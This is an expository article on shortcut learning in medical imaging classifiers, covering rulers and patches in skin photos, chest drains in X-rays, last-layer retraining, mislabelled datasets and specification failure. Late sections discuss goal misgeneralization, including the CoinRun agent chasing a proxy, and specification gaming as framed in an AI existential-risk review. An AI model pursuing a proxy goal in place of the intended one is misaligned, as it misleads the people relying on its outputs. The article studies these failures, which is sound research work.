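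A toy experiment by Rieger and colleagues shows how a network can behave when it relies entirely on a shortcut. They gave each handwritten digit its own colour in training, then inverted the colours for the test. An ordinary network was right 0.2% of the time, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it was still sorting the digits by colour. Penalising the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape, raised accuracy to 31%. Colour identified the digit in every training image, whereas half of the benign moles had no patch.

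### Classifying a mole without seeing it

Rulers, ink and patches are only the clues people have noticed. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) looked for the total effect of such clues by hiding the lesion. They used 2,594 images from ISIC and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a collection for teaching doctors.

First they blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible. Then they covered the outline with a black rectangle. Finally they enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the image, to hide the size of most lesions. For each version they trained new networks and tested them on images altered in the same way.

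The scores fell when the researchers removed the lesion and fell further when they also removed its outline. But even with the largest rectangle, the networks did much better than chance, and their AUC was higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had achieved in a separate benchmark. Completely black images gave an AUC of 0.5, as expected. The pattern persisted when the researchers trained the networks on ISIC and tested them on the Atlas, which suggests that the two collections share some of the same clues.

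The comparison with dermatologists is more striking than informative, because the doctors had judged 100 other images and had not trained on the collection those images came from. The Atlas also contains many textbook cases, and a simple checklist that adds up points for features recorded by experts had an AUC of 0.917 on it.

Some medical information may have remained even with the largest rectangle, although Bissoto and colleagues thought none did. Lesions too big for the standard rectangle had a larger one, so the network could still recognise the very largest lesions, and melanomas tend to be larger than moles. The visible skin might also have hinted at a patient's age or sun exposure, which are real risk factors. The researchers thought the edges of the images were unlikely to hold useful information, and left the search for the exact clues to later work. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on training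 fairer skin classifiers, cites the result as implicating rulers, ink, hair and the borders of the frame, but the experiment did not identify specific clues.

A more basic limitation is that these networks were trained on images without the lesion, so they had to use whatever was left. Their success shows that the surroundings contain information about the diagnosis, but an ordinary classifier, trained on whole images, might use little of it. Such a classifier did score higher overall than the networks trained without the lesion, so the lesion must have contributed something.

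The exception was the group of lesions that the Atlas rates as hardest to diagnose, where the networks did about as well with the lesion hidden as with it visible. Bissoto and colleagues inferred that the networks had not properly learned the clinical patterns in these cases and were probably relying on artefacts. If so, the same classifier might use the lesion itself in easy cases and the surrounding image in hard ones, so whether it can recognise melanoma would depend on the patient.

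Networks also scored no better when they were given maps of the structures that dermatologists look for, such as pigment networks and globules, in addition to the normal images. Networks given only information about those structures did worse than networks given only the surrounding skin. The maps were fairly crude, which may explain part of the result.

### Scale bars in recent work

Researchers still find skin classifiers that respond to these marks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a tool that matches a network's internal units to concepts described in words. In a skin classifier built on VGG, a network design from 2014, the tool found one unit that responded to scale bars, another to blue plasters and a third to reddened skin. The classifier used the plaster and red-skin units strongly for the category "other", and the scale-bar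 unit slightly more for melanoma than for other diagnoses. This is more consistent with a modest bias than with the classifier mainly detecting rulers, though the weight of one unit doesn't show how many diagnoses a scale bar would change.

*CAMEO* reports a ruler in the upper right corner of many images in HAM10000, a widely used collection of skin images. The classifier's heat maps consistently highlighted the ruler, which the paper attributes to the heat-map method's strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges. The paper deletes the highlighting from the top 30% and right-hand 40% of each map before using the maps to create new training images. This keeps the ruler out of the maps but doesn't show whether the classifier was using it. Erasing the ruler from the photographs and comparing the classifier's scores before and after would be a more direct test.

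The same problem affects doctors who use the product that Winkler and colleagues tested. FotoFinder's *Moleanalyzer pro* page now advertises a heat map, available in the online version, to help users see whether artefacts may have influenced a score. A highlighted scale bar is a useful warning, but the highlighting might reflect the bar's sharp edges more than its effect on the diagnosis. The doctor can check by photographing the mole again without the bar and comparing the scores.

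## Could the models still find the disease once the shortcut was removed?

Erasing a scale bar from a photograph shows how a classifier answers without it. If the answer is still wrong, the network may lack features that describe the disease, like the imaginary network B, or have them but ignore them, like network A. Last-layer retraining can help tell which. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposed it as a repair for shortcuts that takes little computation, and tested it on images of birds and celebrities. Other researchers have since used it on images of skin lesions and chest X-rays.

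### Refitting the final layer

The final layer adds up a network's features, the numbers z₁ to z_d, after multiplying each one by a weight:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b

Kirichenko and colleagues first train the whole network in the ordinary way, on data that contain the shortcut. They then discard the weights and the constant b, keep everything before them, and compute the features of some images that the network has not seen. They reduce this set until every combination of label and shortcut has the same number of images. Finally they fit new weights by logistic regression, choosing the ones that minimise

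prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The second term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero, which matters because the network may have more features than there are balanced images. The researchers choose λ by fitting on half of the new images and checking the result on the other half. They repeat the final fit ten times with different balanced subsets and average the weights.

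Refitting takes minutes and needs only a few hundred images. It cannot create new features, so any skill it reveals must come from features the network already computed. Refitting is therefore a reasonable substitute for the quick tuning in Shah and colleagues' definition.

The main test was Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of bird photographs pasted onto landscapes. In training, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. An ordinary network correctly classified 74.9% of waterbirds on land. This was its *worst group*, the combination of label and shortcut with the lowest accuracy. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which nearly all the blond people are women, worst-group accuracy in recognising blond hair rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The researchers concluded that the networks had learned the right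 features but weighted them badly, as network A did.

### A good score without training on the task

That conclusion needs a comparison with networks that never had the training in question. Kirichenko and colleagues made several such comparisons, and the worst-group accuracies are below. ImageNet is the large collection of everyday photographs on which many networks start their training.

| Where the features came from | Waterbirds | CelebA |
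|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the task's training images | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The task's training images only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| Neither: whole network trained from scratch on the balanced images | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The last row is the baseline in Shah and colleagues' definition. The bird classifier beats it by 57 points, but that is weaker evidence of retained competence than it looks. A network pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds scored 88.7% once it had a new final layer. Training on the bird pictures added only about four points. Without ImageNet, that training taught the network so little about birds that refitting the final layer gave 53.9%, barely better than chance.

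Izmailov and colleagues found nearly the same thing, with 88.2% before any training on Waterbirds and 92.9% after. With a larger network and a larger version of ImageNet, whose labels include many of the same bird species, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. They advised against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a network learns features.

The result was different for the celebrity photographs, where the fully trained network beat training from scratch on the balanced images by about 10 points and features from ImageNet alone by about 15. Ordinary training had therefore taught the network about hair colour. Either baseline can be the stronger one, so a researcher needs both.

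Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues shows how a high score can mislead. They made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder in the bottom half: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The label depended on the bottom half, but in one version the top digit always matched the label. The trained networks relied entirely on the top digit and got 0% of the worst group right. After refitting, they did well on the 7s and 9s and on the clothes.

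As a control, the researchers trained networks on the top digits alone and then refitted the final layer for the harder task. These networks had seen no clothes before the refitting, but they told coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy, about as well as the networks trained on the full images. Training on the full images clearly helped only with the 7s and 9s (99% against 92%). On cars and trucks, the control reached 61.4% and the network trained on the full images did no better, so that training had taught it almost nothing about vehicles.

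When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of the training images instead of all of them, the networks beat the control on every task. A few exceptions to the shortcut were enough for them to learn the harder feature.

### Coloured patches and a lower threshold

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to the ISIC skin photographs, some of which contain coloured patches. The researchers took a network trained on ImageNet, trained it further on 16,359 of these photographs, and then refitted its final layer on 240 others, 60 for each combination of diagnosis (benign or malignant) and patch (present or absent). No photograph of a malignant lesion contained a patch, so they pasted patches onto some of them to create that group.

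These are the accuracies in the test set, averaged over five training runs.

| Group | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The share of malignant lesions found rose by 21 points in the first row, but the score in the second row fell by almost 17. A classifier that calls more lesions malignant would produce both changes without getting any better at telling the two groups apart, so the first-row gain alone is not enough to establish a hidden ability.

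The training set had about 7.5 benign lesions for each malignant one, while the 240 refitting images had equal numbers of each. A final layer fitted to equal numbers needs less evidence to call a lesion malignant, so the threshold would have moved even if the photographs had contained no patches.

The average accuracy on the two groups without patches rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%, and even that may overstate the improvement. If the scores of benign and malignant lesions without patches each follow a bell curve of the same width, the accuracies imply an AUC of about 0.92 before refitting and 0.90 after. By the same estimate, the network with its original weights and a lower threshold could have found 86% of the malignant lesions and correctly cleared about 81% of the benign ones, which is better than the refitted network did. Le and colleagues did not report AUCs, and real scores may not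 follow bell curves, but the table gives little reason to think that refitting uncovered an ability the original weights had suppressed.

The models already had the ability to detect the disease. An AUC of around 0.9 on lesions without patches is close to the 0.87 that Rieger and colleagues measured for their ordinary network on similar images. Some of this ability may have come from pretraining on ImageNet. Nobody tested this by refitting a network that had never trained on skin images.

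### What the pasted patches did

Pasting patches onto images of malignant lesions allowed a direct test that the archive alone could not provide. Judging by the study's counts, the 479 patched malignant images in the test set seem to be copies of the 479 unpatched ones. A network that had learned "patch means benign" should have missed far more of the patched copies. Before refitting, the study's network found 65.0% of the patched lesions and 64.4% of the originals.

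Pasting in patches hardly changed the network's answers on average, although the result for the patched copies varied by several points between training runs. The network may have relied on patches much less than its heat maps suggested, or the pasted patches may not have looked enough like real ones to have the same effect.

After refitting, the network found 98.6% of the patched copies but only 85.8% of the originals. A final layer that used only the lesion would have scored about the same on both, since the patch adds no information about whether a lesion is cancerous. Pasting in patches was meant to break the first shortcut, but it probably introduced another. Among the 240 refitting images, every patch beside a malignant lesion was artificial and every patch beside a benign one was real, so any visible trace of editing would have predicted cancer.

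Le and colleagues also looked at which units the refitted layer used. Refitting had set 96% of the layer's weights to zero, compared with 65% for Waterbirds. Some of the dropped units responded mainly to patches or to the edges of the image. Some of the units that were kept responded only to the lesion. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one.

The mixed units limit the method because a final layer can change how much weight such a unit gets, but cannot keep its response to the lesion while removing its response to the patch. The researchers offered two explanations. Logistic regression may have been a poor way to pick out the clean units, which would be a problem of weighting, or the original training may have left the network without good enough features of the lesion, which would mean that some competence was missing. Their evidence was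 a small number of example images with activation maps, and they themselves doubted the accuracy of such maps.

### Undrained lungs

For collapsed lungs, the relevant ability is recognising an untreated collapse. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks of the same type as CheXNet on the NIH collection and refitted the final layer. They measured performance by the lower of two AUCs, one for collapses with a drain and one for collapses without, each against all the images that showed no collapse.

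| Training | Worst-group AUC before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.688 | 0.716 |
| With extra weight on the rarer label | 0.713 | 0.725 |

Changing the threshold alone cannot improve these figures, unlike the accuracies for skin lesions. But the gains are small, and giving extra weight to the rarer label during training achieved most of the first gain without any refitting. Across 40 networks of different designs, the method also gave less consistent results on X-rays than on the other datasets.

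Izmailov and colleagues suggested that the original networks had already weighted their features correctly. If so, the networks had no neglected ability that a new final layer could restore, which would rule out the kind of failure that network A illustrates. The features would also contain little information about untreated collapses, since even the best possible weights gave an AUC of only 0.72. The X-rays contain more information than that, because the classifier that Pedersen and colleagues fitted to MedCLIP reached 0.812 on NIH patients without drains, although in a somewhat different test.

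The more serious objection is that the refitting images were unsuitable. A balanced set needs images of patients who have a drain but no collapse, and Izmailov and colleagues had none with labels. The collection does contain some such images, including the three that Pedersen and colleagues found by eye, but Izmailov and colleagues believed it contained none.

Without that group, Izmailov and colleagues refitted on all the images they had, which were 10,714 without a collapse, 300 with a collapse and a drain, and 204 with a collapse and no drain. The drain was still a useful clue in these images, so refitting was unlikely to stop the new layer from using it. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, later tested refitting on four standard benchmarks, none of them medical. They found that it brought no improvement when the new data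 had the same mix of groups as the training data, and that the benefit came mainly from a better balance. One would therefore expect a small gain on the X-rays whatever the networks had learned.

The test still gives some evidence that the models had limited competence on untreated lungs. Two in five of the collapses used for refitting had no drain, and a strong feature of the collapse itself would have helped the new layer recognise them, but the refitting found little of use. A better-balanced test could overturn this conclusion. The Munich collection would suit such a test because it does include labelled images of a drain without a collapse.

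Izmailov and colleagues also refitted networks that had trained only on everyday photographs. For every design they tried, training on the X-rays improved the worst-group result. The networks had therefore learned something useful, if limited, from the X-rays.

### Looking in the earlier layers

A network may compute a useful feature in an early layer and discard it before the final layer, so refitting the final layer cannot recover it. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) looked for such features by fitting a linear classifier to the outputs of every layer, using balanced data. They kept only the features with the largest weights and trained a new classifier on those.

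| Dataset | Worst group, final layer only | Worst group, features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

On skin lesions the gain was 2.4 points, no larger than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 2.6 points for the first figure and 1.8 for the second). Most of the selected features came from late layers. The search found little evidence that the network had discarded a good feature of the lesions early on, although it could only find information that a weighted sum can extract.

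The same study shows how much the conclusion can depend on which part of the network researchers retune. When Hameed and colleagues adjusted only the scaling numbers between the layers, again using balanced data, worst-group accuracy on the skin lesions was 53.6%. Someone who had tried only that version would have concluded that the network had learned much less about skin lesions. Retuning more of the network is not always better. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues got 93.1% by refitting the last layer and 90.7% by retraining the last block of layers from scratch, because a few hundred images are too few to retrain that much of the network. A low score after retuning may reflect a poor choice of method, so a high score, measured against the right baselines, is stronger evidence of retained competence than a low score is of missing competence.

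### How much survives a strong shortcut

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) directly measured how much information about a disease remained in a network's features after training with a shortcut. In one experiment, the network was trained to find fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In another, it was trained to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans, and the shortcut was a pattern of artificial image noise. They chose training images so that the shortcut matched the disease label 95% of the time.

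Their networks reduced each image to four numbers, two for predicting the disease (z₁) and two for predicting the shortcut (z₂). Ordinary training minimised only the prediction errors. *Disentanglement* methods try to keep information about the shortcut out of the disease numbers, in most cases by adding a penalty:

total error = prediction error + λ × dependence between z₁ and z₂

One of the best versions measured dependence by distance correlation, which is zero only if the two sets of numbers are statistically independent. It also used rebalancing, which means showing the network the rare combinations of disease and shortcut more often.

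The table gives the models' AUCs for detecting the disease on two tests, one where the shortcut was uninformative and one where it was wrong 95% of the time.

| Training | X-rays, uninformative | X-rays, mostly wrong | Eye scans, uninformative | Eye scans, mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing only | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

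A network that detected only the patient's sex would have scored 0.50 on the first X-ray test and 0.05 on the second. The ordinary network scored 0.79 and 0.46, so it relied heavily on the shortcut but also used real evidence of disease, or at least evidence unrelated to sex.

Müller and Berens then checked what the two disease numbers contained. They predicted each image's label from the 30 images with the most similar numbers. Guessing would be right half the time. After ordinary training on X-rays, accuracy was 68% for the disease and 85% for the patient's sex. With the best methods, accuracy was 80% for the disease and close to chance for sex. On the eye scans, accuracy for the disease was 84% after ordinary training and 94% with the best methods.

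The models still contained some information about the disease, but the shortcut had kept them from learning more. Rebalancing used the same training images and raised the X-ray AUC from 0.79 to 0.88, so the missing information could have been learned from them. The same network therefore had both a partial failure of capability and a partly wrong goal.

A larger network might lose less of its ability to detect the disease. Müller and Berens's network had only two numbers to represent both the disease and the shortcut, while the network Le and colleagues used for skin lesions has 2,048 features. Müller and Berens also started training from random values, without the pretraining on everyday photographs that helps most medical classifiers.

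The effect also depends on how reliably the shortcut predicts the disease, which Müller and Berens varied. On the eye scans, their methods made a clear difference only when the shortcut was right at least 90% of the time. At 98%, the best methods improved the AUC by 0.4 to 0.5 on the test where the shortcut was mostly wrong. On X-rays, several methods already helped when the shortcut was right 70% to 85% of the time. Palepu and Beam's planted symbols were right in 81% of the training images but did no such damage, so a shortcut of about the same strength can reduce competence in one network but not in another.

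## When does the fault lie in the labels or the question rather than in the model?

Retuning shows how well a network can learn to reproduce a set of labels. If the labels are wrong, or answer a different question from the one doctors have, a network can reproduce them well and still be dangerous. When a network that fit the labels perfectly would still do the wrong thing, the fault is a *specification failure*. The clearest medical example doesn't involve images.

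### Cost as a stand-in for illness

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

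The score was supposed to identify people with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the software to predict medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with a median score, the following year's costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues linked to barriers to care and to patients' dealings with doctors. The software did not use race as an input, but as they wrote, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

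A better cost predictor would therefore have had the same fault. The researchers trained new models, changing only the label. With total cost as the label, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black, compared with 26.7% when the label was the number of active chronic conditions. As expected, the patients chosen by the second model accounted for less of the total cost (12.1%, compared with 16.5%). The records could support the intended task, and the failure did not require a distribution shift.

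The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a real model has to predict, so the experiment with different labels better shows what a new target would achieve.

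*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) lists this case as specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The word "gaming" fits poorly, because the software found no loophole and predicted what its developers had asked it to predict. Whether the specification failed also depends on what the software was for. Obermeyer and colleagues considered cost a partly reasonable choice because the programmes are meant to save money. An insurer that only wanted to forecast its spending could use the same model without any specification failure.

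### Labels taken from written reports

Large chest X-ray collections usually get their labels from a program that searches radiologists' reports for the names of diseases. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner checked the labels in ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection. He looked at 50 images with each label and judged whether the finding was there, once accepting any image that could plausibly show it and once using a standard closer to clinical practice.

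| Label | Correct, permissive review | Correct, clinical standard | Correct, by the collection's makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | not given |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |

The program's developers had measured its accuracy on a different collection. Oakden-Rayner's figures are rough because they come from one reader and 50 images per label, and because the public images have so few shades of grey that he often could not see anything behind the heart. Radiologists also disagree with one another. When another team relabelled some of the images, the original labels scored 0.288 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false findings, but individual radiologists scored only 0.35 to 0.44.

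Some labelling errors come from the text-mining program. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report on a feverish patient whose doctor wanted to rule out pneumonia. The radiologist saw nothing to suggest it, but the program labelled the image as pneumonia. Even a perfect program would miss some findings, because radiologists leave out those that are already known and sometimes write only that nothing has changed. In ChestX-ray14, 84% of the images come from patients with more than one X-ray, so such omissions could be common.

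*VisualCheXbert* (2021) used a design that can separate the two sources of error. One radiologist labelled the reports without seeing the X-rays, while five others labelled the X-rays and settled each finding by majority vote. Radiologists produced both sets of labels, so the text-mining program cannot have caused any difference between them.

Wrong labels do not always teach a network the wrong task. Suppose a fraction *a* of diseased images have the label "healthy" and a fraction *b* of healthy images have the label "diseased", and that these mistakes have nothing to do with anything else in the picture. Then, for any image,

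chance of a "diseased" label = b + (1 − a − b) × chance of disease

As long as a and b add up to less than 1, images more likely to show disease are also more likely to have the label, so the best ranking for the faulty labels is also the best for the disease. Random mistakes slow learning and lower the measured AUC, which can make a competent model look worse than it is, but they do not reward the model for learning a different task.

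The emphysema label is different because its mistakes follow a pattern. Doctors use "emphysema" for a lung disease and "subcutaneous emphysema" for air trapped under the skin. The program confused the two, and 86% of the images with this label showed air under the skin. A network that learned to detect that air would do well on held-back images from the same collection but be nearly useless for finding the lung disease. Its behaviour would look like competent pursuit of a wrong goal, but the labels set that goal. Somebody has to look at the images to discover the problem.

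### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

Oakden-Rayner judged 90% of the pneumothorax labels he reviewed in ChestX-ray14 correct, apparently one of the better results for that dataset, but he seems to have counted a chest drain as enough evidence. Many of the images with a drain showed no other sign of a collapsed lung, probably because the treatment had worked. Among images without a drain, 60% of the labels were correct. This figure is very uncertain because he reviewed 50 images, and if drains were as common in them as he reported for the label (80%), only about ten had none.

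Oakden-Rayner accepted that a patient with a drain technically "has a pneumothorax", but asked what a model could learn from such labels except the appearance of drains. The label matches the condition in the patient's medical record, but it is less clearly true of the image and does not identify which patients need urgent attention.

One could call this a specification failure, or say that the labels are fine but the sample has too few untreated patients. The answer depends on the kind of image, as we can see if we imagine a hospital looking for untreated collapses with a model that fits the labels perfectly.

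| X-ray labelled as pneumothorax | What the perfectly fitted model would do | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Visible collapse, no drain | Correctly raise the alarm | More such images |
| Visible collapse, with a drain | Raise an alarm about a treated patient | A separate label for treated cases |
| Drain, lung expanded again | Raise an alarm about a treated patient, with no collapse to see | A new label |
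| No collapse and no drain | Raise a false alarm | Correct the label |

The last three rows are specification failures for this purpose, but they all lead to unnecessary alarms. Missing untreated collapses is the more serious danger, and CheXNet's results pointed to it. The label is right for untreated patients, so a perfect fit to the labels would not cause these misses. They have to come from the small number of untreated cases and from training that made it easy to rely on the drain instead of the collapse. The treated-patient problem is therefore partly about what the label means, but its most harmful effect comes mainly from the sample.

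### A true prediction that would have been bad advice

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model, made of readable rules, learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

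The rule correctly described the records, and the labels correctly recorded whether each patient had died. But the records showed how patients fared with the care they received, while the hospital needed to know how they would fare if it sent them home. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% would die without it. A model that predicts a 5% risk for them fits the records exactly, but a hospital that uses it to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 10% will send home these patients, who then face a 25% risk of death.

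The asthma case is a specification failure by the test of perfect fit, because a more accurate model of the same records would learn the asthma rule more firmly. It also differs from the ruler and hospital cases. A ruler in the image does not change whether a lesion is a melanoma, so the same answer is right in every clinic. An asthmatic patient's risk depends on treatment, which the model's inputs do not include. The right answer for the same record therefore depends on whether the model is used to predict what will happen under current care or to decide whether to provide that care.

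The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The team decided not to try the networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule, and they knew of ways to correct it, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care, and a network might then have recommended sending them home.

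Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a type of model that is easier to inspect. It gives each feature its own curve and adds them up, along with a few terms for pairs of features:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for pairs of features

The model had an AUC of 0.858, slightly above logistic regression's 0.843, and it also learned that asthma lowered the risk. It learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. An expert can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, based on medical knowledge rather than the records. This would probably lower the model's measured AUC a little, because asthmatic patients in the test records were also more likely to survive.

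Retained competence is almost impossible to test here, because a researcher would have to retune the model on the outcomes of asthmatic patients whom hospitals had sent home without intensive care. Caruana (2017) pointed out in a later talk that collecting those data would be unethical.

### Refried beans and knees

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling deliberately gave networks questions that should not be answerable from an X-ray. They used more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, and trained networks to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. Murphy reports an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer in *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

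The predictions of beer drinking from knee X-rays have no medical basis. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, attributes them to differences such as the X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. The networks could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers tried to remove one of these cues, a network would learn to use another it had previously ignored, so the corrections helped only slightly. A separate study, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), had already warned of a potential shortcut in predicting patients' outcomes from X-rays.

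Neither of the two main diagnoses fits. A knee has no known sign of bean eating, so the networks had no competence to retain, and it makes little sense to say they lacked one they should have had. The attempt to identify criminals from their faces has the same problem. The diet labels may have been perfectly accurate, and the networks predicted them better than chance, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the knee itself reveals a person's diet.

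A person with full understanding could do these tasks if they knew where and when each X-ray was taken and how eating habits varied between places, although *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) argues that the tasks should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding. Some of the clues may even have been in the knees themselves, which differ between men and women and change with age. Drinking habits may also differ by sex and age, which might help explain why beer was easier to predict than beans.

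The experiment is most worrying for questions that sound more sensible. If a network used knee X-rays to predict who would recover well after surgery, with an AUC of 0.73, a researcher might easily believe it had found a new sign in the bone. Hill told Dartmouth Health that the burden of proof "just goes way up" when people use such models to discover new patterns. The matched test that Badgeley and colleagues applied to hip fractures would be one way to meet that burden.

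### When the data never separate the disease from the shortcut

The hardest case to classify is a dataset in which every label is right and the shortcut always agrees with the label. The early COVID-19 collections were like this. Positive and negative images came from different sources, so a network had no way to learn from the training images that it should detect the disease rather than the source.

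Shah and colleagues would call this specification correct but incomplete, or "underspecified". They distinguish the objective the designers want, the objective they use to train the system, and the objective that best describes the system's behaviour. The specification is at fault if the training objective differs from what the designers want, whereas goal misgeneralization occurs if the system's behaviour departs from the training objective.

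CoinRun fits this scheme well. The game rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it is, so the reward rule is still right on levels the agent has never played, and the agent's behaviour there departs from it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they fixed the problem without changing the rule. Placing the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

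A classifier's training objective usually measures only its accuracy on a particular list of images, so it doesn't cover images outside that list. A network that detects the source of a COVID-19 image matches every label on its list. It does what its developers wrote down but not what they wanted, so by Shah and colleagues' own scheme the fault lies in the specification. The developers also chose the images. If they collected all the sick patients from one place and all the healthy ones from another, it seems strange to call their instructions correct and the network's goal wrong. Oakden-Rayner's question about drains applies even more strongly here, because the model had no exceptions to learn from.

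The best reply is that the specification includes how the labels are produced, not just the finished list. The COVID-19 labels need not contradict what the developers wanted to know. A laboratory test would give the right label for a patient at a third hospital, so more labels of the same kind could correct the network. More cost records could not correct the software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because a very sick patient with low costs would still have a label that contradicts what its developers wanted to know.

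This reply is persuasive, and it fits the definition of specification failure used here. A model that predicts cost perfectly must do the wrong thing, but a model could fit the COVID-19 labels perfectly either by recognising the disease or by exploiting differences between the two data sources. "Incomplete" is therefore the better description, although it does not excuse the developers, who could have seen that the sources differed.

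Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many models that fit the training data and asking a person to decide whenever they disagree. When the data are incomplete, a disease detector and a source detector will disagree about a sick patient from the "healthy" source, so a person will review the case. If the models are trained to predict cost, those that fit well will tend to miss the same patients, so the method will give no warning. It could also fail on incomplete data if every training run produces a model that uses the same easy shortcut.

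Even if the specification is only incomplete, the result may not be goal misgeneralization. Hadshar describes misgeneralized goals as perfectly correlated with the intended ones in training, which would make the COVID-19 collections a prime example. But a perfect correlation also removes much of the pressure to learn the disease, as it did for some of the harder features in Kirichenko and colleagues' digit experiment. A COVID-19 detector trained on correct labels may therefore have learned only the source and not the disease.

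## Which tests of a model's outputs exposed shortcuts?

A hospital that buys an imaging classifier usually cannot see the training data or retrain the model's layers. But it can choose which images to feed in and compare the resulting scores. Researchers used this method to find many of the shortcuts described so far.

The choice of images determines what such a test reveals about the kind of failure. If the shortcut and the disease point to different answers, the scores show which one the model relies on. If the shortcut is the same in every image, any remaining ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones must come from something else. But no choice of images can reveal a disease feature that a network computes and then gives no weight, as the imaginary network A does, so finding one requires retraining.

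### Testing at another hospital

In external testing, researchers run the model on images from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. They don't need to know the shortcut in advance. The pneumonia and COVID-19 detectors scored lower in such tests, but researchers needed further experiments to link the drops to the source of the images. External testing can also miss a shortcut that both hospitals share, as DeGrave and colleagues warned.

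A low score on external data does not reliably show which models rely on shortcuts. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) trained some networks on X-rays with the lungs blacked out and others on X-rays showing only the lungs, all from the Spanish PadChest collection, then tested them on complete X-rays from the NIH. For fluid around the lungs, the networks trained without the lungs had an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.53 for those trained on only the lungs and 0.72 for those trained on complete images. With looser, rectangular masks, the networks trained without the lungs did worse than those trained on only the lungs, at 0.58 and 0.67.

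The lungs-only networks may have done badly because complete X-rays looked nothing like their training images. This kind of loss of competence can lower AUC as much as a misleading shortcut can.

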